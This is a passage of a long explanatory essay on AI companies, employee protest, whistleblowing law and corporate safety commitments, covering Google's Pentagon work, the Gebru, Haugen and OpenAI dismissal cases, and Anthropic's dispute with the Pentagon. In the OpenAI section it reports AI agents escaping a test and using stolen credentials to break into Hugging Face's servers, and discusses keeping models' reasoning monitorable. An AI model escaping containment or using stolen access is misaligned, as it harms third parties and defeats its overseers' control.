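| Google and the Pentagon, 2026 | No | Yes | Google signed and kept the contract |

The Next Web argues that the Maven protest succeeded because Google could easily afford to lose a few million dollars. The contract was worth about $9 million, less than a hundredth of 1% of the company's revenue in 2018, but emails leaked at the time suggested that Google's sales staff hoped for as much as $250 million a year eventually. Military revenue was still small for Google in the 2020s, since an award it received from the Pentagon in July 2025 had a ceiling of $200 million. Present income alone therefore does not explain why Google behaved so differently than it had in 2018.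 It may have been thinking about future contracts, since The Next Web puts the whole market for classified AI at tens of billions of dollars.

**Government pressure** probably explains more. Google lost one contract by refusing in 2018. In 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk for insisting on its red lines and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products. Platformer reported that the administration had also threatened to use a wartime production law against the company. Google sold other services to the government and was a defendant in antitrust cases, so it had good reason to fear angering the administration. Still, Microsoft filed a brief supporting Anthropic, which suggests that a large contractor had some room to disagree.

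Companies often say that someone else will do the work if they refuse. Palantir did replace Google on Project Maven, but the employees' protest still changed Google's decision. Palantir's availability affected what the military could obtain more than it affected what Google decided. In 2026, Google's rivals also gave it an excuse, because almost all of them had accepted similar terms.

**Scarce skills.** Former and current employees told Nolan that layoffs and spending cuts had weakened staff since 2018. But Steinhorn, whose newsletter supports organised labour, reports that DeepMind's researchers are very hard to replace and that the lab has had no layoffs in years. Both may be right, because AI has made ordinary programmers easier to replace while competition between labs has made a few researchers extremely valuable. Turner's plan relied on that difference, but there is no public sign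 that any of those researchers told Pichai to choose between them and the contract.

The three cases differed in how much publicity they received. Microsoft acted when reporters could describe exactly what a customer was doing. OpenAI acted when users began to leave, which was easy because other chatbots were available. Google's agreement attracted less attention, even inside the company. Some employees had not heard of the staff letter, and Google never announced the agreement to them. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that after 2018 Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. Classified work is also the work reporters are least likely to be able to describe.

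Five disputes can't show which of these factors matters most. Several changed together between 2018 and 2026, so either the weaker position of staff or the stronger pressure from government could alone explain Google's decision. The two disputes over Israeli contracts also differed in many ways besides publicity. The cases aren't a fair sample either, because people hear about a protest when someone leaks a letter or quits, but seldom hear about a contract that a company quietly declined after a few senior engineers complained.

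The number of signatures is a poor guide to success. Thousands of people signed a petition after the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru left Google in a dispute in 2020, but she did not return. A victory can also be temporary. The weapons pledge lasted less than seven years, and Google's leaders removed it without asking the employees who had fought for it.

### Whom do the protesters speak for?

One objection is that these employees are a small minority. Roughly 4% of the workforce at Alphabet, Google's parent company, signed the Maven letter. About 1,000 people eventually signed the 2026 letter, according to the DeepMind researcher Nolan interviewed, which is around half of 1% of a much larger workforce. The 98% result at DeepMind came from a vote open only to existing union members.

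An employee who did not sign the letter may have supported the contract, not cared, been afraid to sign or not known about the letter. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation, and her own contract barred her from ever criticising the company. Google says it has strict rules against retaliation, and according to Steinhorn it is looking at changing that clause. A secret ballot of the London staff would be much better evidence than any letter, though someone might vote for a union to get better pay and have no objection to the Pentagon.

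A more serious problem is that the protesters don't represent the public. The Pentagon answers to an elected president and Congress, while DeepMind's staff are unelected. Citizens may want their armed forces to have the best available software, and there are few polls on particular military uses that could show whether they do. If 600 engineers could decide what the military may buy, their values would override everyone else's.

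The strength of this objection depends on what the employees ask for. They need no mandate for a right to refuse a project personally, because the company can still give the work to someone else. Restoring the weapons pledge would bind the whole company, so it needs a better justification. But Google's executives have no public mandate either, and they wrote the pledge and removed it on their own authority. The demand to end all US military use of Google's AI is the hardest to defend against this objection, because it would also rule out defensive uses that many citizens probably support.

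Some protesters asked for less than this. The researcher who spoke to Nolan hoped staff could at least get the company's leaders to be more open about their military contracts. Employees don't have to represent anyone to ask for that, and voters can't judge whether the Pentagon is using AI the way they want if neither it nor its suppliers will disclose what they have agreed.

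## What happens when one employee speaks out?

When neither a company nor its customer will describe a project, the public may learn about it only if an employee discloses it. Whistleblowing means disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone with the power to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. A whistleblower often faces the employer alone, whereas the Google staff who protested over military work shared the risk with hundreds of colleagues.

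### Timnit Gebru and Google

Gebru co-led a Google team that studied AI ethics. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. They warned that training these models used a lot of energy, that the internet text used to train them contained prejudices nobody could fully check, and that readers could mistake fluent output for understanding. Google was already using such models in its search engine.

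In November a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google didn't meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, telling them that their work on the company's diversity programmes made no difference. In early December Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, and that her email to the group was not what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had never resigned and that Google had fired her.

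Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, wrote that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", including work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said that reviewers needed two weeks but received the paper only a day before its deadline. Colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at such short notice. Dean may have been right about the missing research, but authors can usually fix such gaps in a revision, so his criticism better explains a request for changes than an order to withdraw the paper.

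Sundar Pichai apologised that Gebru's departure had led some staff to doubt their place at Google. The company promised new procedures for sensitive departures and tied some executives' performance reviews to diversity goals. In February 2021 it also fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the team with Gebru. Google said Mitchell had copied confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

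The paper came out in March, and the dispute probably brought it far more readers. Gebru's complaints about discrimination may have had some legal protection, but her criticism of language models had little, because she wasn't accusing Google of breaking a law.

### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Haugen worked on election misinformation as a product manager at Facebook. After the company broke up her team in December 2020, she concluded that it would not fix the harms its own researchers had found. She copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before leaving in May 2021.

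She gave documents to Congress and to The Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories about them in September. Her lawyers also filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. In October she revealed her identity on television and testified to a Senate committee.

Haugen mainly accused Facebook of repeatedly putting growth ahead of safety. According to one internal slide, Instagram, which Facebook owns, made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Other documents dealt with a 2018 change to how Facebook ranked posts. The change was meant to encourage conversation but also rewarded posts that made people angry.

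Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it illogical to think the company would promote angry content, since advertisers don't want to appear beside it. The company said the press had misread the Instagram research. The one-in-three figure described girls who already had body image issues, and on 11 of the 12 problems in the study, more of the affected girls said Instagram helped than said it hurt. Facebook also pointed out that Haugen had not worked on the research. The correction about the one-in-three figure was fair, but outsiders could check it only because Haugen had leaked the research and Facebook had then published some of the slides.

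Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13 before Haugen revealed her name. In 2023 dozens of American states sued the company, now called Meta, over harm to young people. European politicians cited her evidence in debates about the Digital Services Act, though the European Commission had proposed that law before she spoke. Facebook also restricted employees' access to some internal discussion groups about safety, which would have made it harder for another employee with similar doubts to find information.

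Haugen had two advantages that many developers lack. The SEC complaints alleged that Facebook had misled its investors, so a dispute about teenagers and angry posts also involved a possible breach of securities law. She also told The New York Times that she could afford to live without a job for the time being because she had bought cryptocurrency at the right moment.

### Three safety researchers and OpenAI

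In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. On October 1 OpenAI dismissed three employees: Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact at the company; Mikita Balesni, who also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

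Korbak, Wang and Balesni had argued inside OpenAI for keeping models "monitorable". Many safety checks depend on reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, and some new designs make less of this working visible. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, the three urge OpenAI and its rivals not to adopt changes that make models harder to monitor. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to prevent such changes, which meant talking to people outside OpenAI.

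OpenAI had been looking for the source of a leak. On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the company's new Astra model used a design that made its reasoning less visible. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI's security team then called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research. It found that they had set messages in their chats with him to disappear.

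OpenAI said publicly that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specifics.

The researchers deny leaking to The Information and point out that the article harmed their own work on an agreement. They describe three separate grounds for dismissal. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her access to that inbox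 for recruiting, its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported the mistake within minutes. Balesni said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from anything he shared.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. Disappearing messages are a common privacy setting, but they also destroy the record that could show whether the sender did anything wrong. The letter doesn't mention Greenblatt, but it does say that during the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time". That makes an honest mistake more likely and makes it harder for OpenAI to maintain that its policies were clear.

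In late October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also wrote that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that models could ship on time. If this is accurate, the employees raised their concerns internally, as companies prefer, and it didn't work. The representatives asked for answers by November 13, but a letter from individual members can't compel a company to reply.

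The politicians call the three "apparent whistleblowers", while the researchers say that they were doing their jobs and never gave confidential information to outsiders. Whether or not they were whistleblowers, the effect on colleagues may be much the same. Korbak and colleagues write that if normal conduct can suddenly lead to dismissal, "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Even if the company had good reason to fire all three, the remaining staff cannot learn from the case what they may say to an outside safety group, because the company has not disclosed the details.

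### What keeps people quiet

OpenAI had already faced a dispute over what its employees could say. In May 2024 Vox reported that the company asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it and to keep the agreements secret. People who refused could lose their vested equity, the share of the company they had already earned. One former researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign although he believed this would cost his family about 85% of its wealth.

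Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause and that it embarrassed him. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such terms. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises. The threat of losing equity may have kept employees silent without OpenAI carrying it out, since the company had no reason to cancel the equity of anyone who stayed silent.

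A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI. About half signed anonymously, and three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signers asked AI companies to accept four commitments:

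- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed"

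Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signers for giving few details of what they thought was dangerous. The lack of detail made their warning hard to assess, but it also illustrated their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from saying more. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and agreed that debate about the technology was important.

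Companies can deter disclosure without threats or unusual contracts. Suppose an engineer receives $800,000 in shares that vest in equal parts over four years. If fired after two years, the engineer would lose $400,000 in unvested shares as well as a salary. Engineers on H-1B visas would also generally have 60 days to find a new sponsor or change status. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and their researchers often know each other, so a reputation for leaking could follow someone to every employer in the field.

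The signers of the 2024 letter also pointed out that most whistleblower protection covers reports of illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

### What the law protects

California partly filled this gap with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. Someone can report such a danger even if the company has broken no rule.

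The table compares SB 53 with three other sets of rules and with the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that senators from both parties introduced in May 2025. The bill apparently had not become law as of December 2026, and it will lapse in early January if Congress doesn't pass it first.

| Law | Whom it covers | What they may disclose | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's safety rules | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | Lawsuit, court order against retaliation, legal fees |
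| California's general whistleblower law | Employees in any industry | What they reasonably believe is a breach of law | Government agencies, managers, or colleagues with power to investigate | Reinstatement, lost pay, damages, a civil penalty |
| US securities law | Anyone who reports to the SEC | Possible breaches of securities law, such as misleading investors | The SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay, and possibly 10–30% of large penalties |
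| EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | Workers, contractors, former staff, applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches, or reasonable suspicions of breaches, of the AI Act | Internal channels, authorities and, under certain conditions, the public | Ban on retaliation, interim relief and compensation under national law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees and contractors | AI security flaws, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

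SB 53 also makes it easier for employees to win in court. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025) describes duties that apply before any dispute. Employers must tell all staff about their rights. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and summarise reports for officers and directors every quarter.

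The list of recipients includes neither journalists nor outside safety organisations, so SB 53 probably wouldn't protect an OpenAI researcher who took a concern to METR or Redwood Research. The law does cover disclosures to California's attorney general, provided the researcher has reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a danger of the required kind, but the three dismissed researchers apparently did not use that route. An engineer who works on advertising and happens to learn of a catastrophic risk may have no protection under SB 53.

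Europe's rules protect more people, but their protection depends more on whether the reported conduct is illegal. The Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's AI Office, which oversees the most capable general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. If a whistleblower shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. Whistleblowers keep these rights even if they have signed a confidentiality agreement.

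Under the directive, people can go public if they have reported a problem to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action, usually within three months. They can go public directly if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent danger to the public interest, or that the authority would probably not deal with the problem properly. Neither SB 53 nor the American law in force that mentions the SEC (see the table) offers a similar right. However, the directive takes effect through national laws, so it is much less useful to an employee in San Francisco than to one in Paris. And until the AI Act's hiring rules apply, an engineer who finds age bias in a hiring tool has no breach of them to report.

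### A lawful product that troubles its developer

In a hypothetical case, a developer in California works on a general chatbot for adults. The company tests a version that ends most answers with a tempting question. People who get this version talk to it longer and sleep 20 minutes less a night on average. The developer thinks this is wrong and proposes switching the questions off after 11 p.m. The manager thanks the developer for the analysis and launches the version unchanged, because monthly use has gone up.

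SB 53 doesn't protect the developer, because the job has nothing to do with critical safety incidents and lost sleep, even among millions of people, is not a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. California's general whistleblower law requires a reasonable belief that the company is breaking some rule, and in this example it isn't. The federal bill, if it became law, would cover a substantial and specific danger to public health, but a court might well decide that losing 20 minutes of sleep falls short.

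The developer may have something to report to the SEC if the company has told investors that it never designs its products to increase the time people spend on them. That statement could be misleading enough to matter to the SEC, as Haugen's lawyers argued about Facebook's statements. If the company has published only a principle such as "we care about wellbeing", the developer has almost nothing to report. Precise promises therefore make it safer for employees to speak out, which gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep them vague. California's SB 53 counters this incentive for the gravest risks. According to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025), certain developers must publish a safety framework, and covered employees can report a large developer that fails to follow its own.

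The developer can still write to senior managers, ask an ethics team to look at the test, or leave and criticise addictive chatbots in general terms. Sending the test results to a newspaper would probably break the confidentiality agreement, and the company could fire the developer and sue. Many people would want to know the results, but the developer might be wrong about them. For instance, the test may have run during a football tournament that kept people up late, and a newspaper might not notice.

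### The case for confidentiality

Companies have serious reasons to keep secrets. An AI developer holds information that could help criminals or foreign governments, including unpublished software flaws and the models themselves. Free Press Journal reports that police arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room, weeks before the company dismissed the three researchers. A security team that had just dealt with this would have reason to take an unexplained leak seriously. An employee who misjudges what is safe to share also can't take the disclosure back.

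Speaking out can also expose trade secrets. If Astra's design was a real advance, describing it could save a competitor months of work. Employees can't always tell which details are valuable, and one who sincerely wants rival companies to agree on safety limits may reveal more than the employer intended while persuading them.

A third argument is that people debate more honestly in private. A researcher who expects their slides to end up in a newspaper may avoid awkward subjects or describe results more vaguely. Facebook's response to Haugen's disclosures suggests that this risk is real. Its researchers had looked for harm to teenagers and recorded what they found, and Facebook suffered more embarrassment than a company that had never investigated.

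These arguments support some limits on disclosure, but not every limit companies have imposed. Security is a reason not to publish a model's design, but a much weaker reason not to describe it confidentially to a government agency. American trade secret law already gives people immunity when they disclose a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. None of the three arguments justifies OpenAI's old exit agreements, which covered criticism that contained no secrets. The signers of the 2024 letter accepted that companies have legitimate secrets, and asked to be allowed to publish confidential information only if there was no other adequate way to raise a concern.

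The argument from honest debate also applies to dismissals. Staff who think they could be fired for talking to an outside expert will be less candid, including with each other. Companies can reply that employees who share secrets also make their colleagues less candid. Both effects are plausible, and none of the three cases shows which is larger.

Outside assessors who agree to protect secrets could meet some of both sides' concerns. In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI, and in November the company announced a first group from four organisations, who can publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information. But an employee may find it difficult to approach one of them privately. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if someone OpenAI has not approved in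 advance contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, the assessors have to involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, but an employee who fears the company's reaction would still have to let it know first.

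## Can a company bind itself to its principles?

OpenAI wrote the rules for its outside assessors and can rewrite them, and most promises that AI companies make about ethics have the same weakness. How tightly a promise binds a company depends on who can change it, who can enforce it and what the company loses by breaking it. A bank loan binds a company tightly because the company can't alter the terms alone, the bank can sue, and a default is expensive. A web page of AI principles is much less binding. The company can edit the page without anyone's permission, as Google did when it removed its weapons pledge in 2025. Outsiders can rarely sue over such a page, and the main consequence of ignoring it is embarrassment.

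### Ethics boards that can only advise

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on applying its AI principles. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member declined to serve. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it, before it had met.

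Google could do this because it had created the council and given it no powers. But stronger powers wouldn't have resolved the disagreement over who should sit on the council. The petitioners saw James as hostile to people AI might harm, while many conservative Americans might have seen her as the member who spoke for them.

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an ethics board that lasted longer. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones for schools. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

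The board couldn't veto the drones, but its members could embarrass the company by leaving. That probably contributed to the pause, although many other people had criticised the plan too. A board can carry out that threat only once. Axon had followed the board's advice on facial recognition when it had no strong reason not to, but it ignored the vote on drones, which its chief executive badly wanted to go ahead with.

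### OpenAI's charter and its foundation

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an unusually demanding promise to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values and concern for safety and came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter defines this as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and no outsider can force it to recognize one.

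OpenAI's non-profit board controlled its business and could, in theory, hold executives to the charter. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Many employees also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. They had the legal power to dismiss him, but they would have lost nearly the whole company if they had stood by their decision. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* cites his return as evidence that governance open to such pressure is unsound.

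In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

The legal form protects the public less than its name suggests. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, and they generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares between them, or a smaller stake if the company is publicly traded. A citizen harmed by a product can't sue under this rule without such a stake.

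The conditions that the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated are more binding, because OpenAI can't quietly drop terms it agreed with public officials. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, and a committee of the foundation can halt a release. However, when the new structure began, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. To halt a release, they would have to overrule decisions they had helped to make.

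### What OpenAI talks about

Outsiders can hold a company only to the promises it makes, so its choice of words matters. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, a January 2026 study, examined how OpenAI wrote about ethics and safety between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 of 424 articles on the company's website contained "ethics" or a related word, compared with 31 of 180 research papers. The website article with the most mentions announced that OpenAI had hired a compliance officer whose previous job title included "ethics". In 2024 the site used "safe" and "safety" 687 times, "risk" 386 times and words about ethics seven times.

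The researchers conclude that OpenAI increasingly leaves out the language of ethics, and they see significant ethics washing, but their word counts support a weaker claim. The website articles contained no words about ethics from 2015 to 2018, so OpenAI had little such language to abandon. Mentions of safety increased greatly, but the yearly figures are totals, which also rise when a company publishes more. Word counts can also mislead when a word has more than one meaning. "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, mostly as a technical term for the strategy an AI system learns.

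The study also didn't compare what the company said with what it did. A promise about safety can be easier to enforce than one about ethics, since a team can test whether a model helps people make weapons. But a company that speaks mainly of safety has promised little about fairness, lost jobs or who should control AI, so critics will find it harder to accuse it of breaking its word there.

### Anthropic's trust

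Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI staff, is also a public benefit corporation. It has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. But according to Anthropic's 2023 description, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

The trust has less direct power over Anthropic's main safety commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. The trustees can object and later replace directors, but they can't veto the text. In April 2026 Anthropic let them request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve its choice of reviewers. The trustees have apparently never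 opposed management in public, so it is hard to know whether they could do it more successfully than OpenAI's board did in 2023.

### The refusal to the Pentagon

The best public test of an AI company's red lines came from a customer, the Pentagon. It had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

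In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address.

On February 24, 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied on February 26 that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business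 with the company. Formal notices of the supply-chain designation followed in early March.

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a government contract. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, although a court order in late March limited the damage.

Anthropic accepted these consequences for a restriction it could hardly enforce. The California court found that the limits existed only in the contract. The company couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. Keeping the red lines meant Anthropic had not agreed to the two uses, but it couldn't have known whether they were happening.

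The government mainly argued that such choices belong to it. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, argued that the people "most accountable to the American people" should set the terms of war. Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belong to the military and said its two exceptions concerned only broad types of use.

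A disputed claim by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, strengthens the government's case. He told the court that the company had offered to consider exceptions to a red line if the military called it in real time. A manager who answered such a call would have taken part in an operational decision. A fixed ban avoids this problem because the military knows in advance what it can't use Claude for. In either case, the argument gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else, but not to make companies that sell to the military stop using Claude for unrelated work.

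### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes how the rulings relate to each other.

| | Federal court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk under the law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
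| Did Anthropic meet the definition? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The court set aside one designation and the wider bans | The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its supply chain |

Judge Rita Lin in California thought the government's conduct undermined its case. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while the same restrictions were in force. Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

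The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a 2–1 decision, relied on a broader law. The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked, so the Pentagon couldn't be sure Claude would work when needed. The majority said the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", even if Anthropic's intentions were noble. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

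The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so both rulings can stand. They are harder to reconcile on motive, since one court found retaliation for speech and the other found an ordinary contract dispute. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because that court has reversed three major rulings in the government's favour since 2018.

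If the Washington ruling stands, every company that sells AI to the US military will risk losing more business by setting a red line. Before 2026, a supplier that refused to allow a particular use of its AI could expect to lose a contract, but now it could also lose work with other military suppliers. An executive who privately agrees with Anthropic might reasonably decide not to announce a red line.

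### The pause that Anthropic no longer promises

On the day of Hegseth's ultimatum, Anthropic replaced its safety policy. Since 2023 it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The new policy doesn't include that promise, and it separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

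Anthropic gave several reasons. It had found it hard to tell when a model crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Governments had also moved more slowly than it had hoped, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. In the policy itself, Anthropic gives most weight to competition. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the world could become less safe.

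Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added some duties. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it describes as public but not binding. It still promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead of all its competitors, or if its competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. Any company has that freedom, so the clarification reassures only people who already trust Anthropic's judgement.

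The old promise was weaker than many people believed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, point out that a footnote had let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protection. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but came to prefer an honest policy to a commitment that Anthropic would probably not have kept.

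They still see losses. A pause by a leading company would have been a believable warning because of what the company would have given up, whereas a report in which a company calls the risk unacceptable and then defends a launch would attract far less attention. Anthropic also sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and some might use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. In July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described a wider retreat, though many of those companies had their own reasons to relax their policies.

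According to Semafor, a board member explained that Anthropic no longer wanted to be "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, who had his crew tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. This worked because the crew refused to untie him. Anthropic's directors, however, had always been able to release the company from its promise, and they did so once they expected the promise to become expensive.

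Anthropic lost some trust over the change. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi cites a Wall Street Journal report that competitive pressure had led the company to scale back its safety commitments. Thezvi writes that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its word, and that some now think no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Williams and Freund report a related complaint that Anthropic had let people believe its promise to pause was more binding than it was.

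This criticism shows that breaking or loosening a public promise can damage a company's reputation, though not that Anthropic's models are more dangerous than its competitors' models. Reputational damage is one of the few penalties a voluntary commitment carries, and it falls mainly on companies that made a promise. A competitor that never offered to pause had no such promise to abandon, and other companies may conclude that it is safer to promise less.

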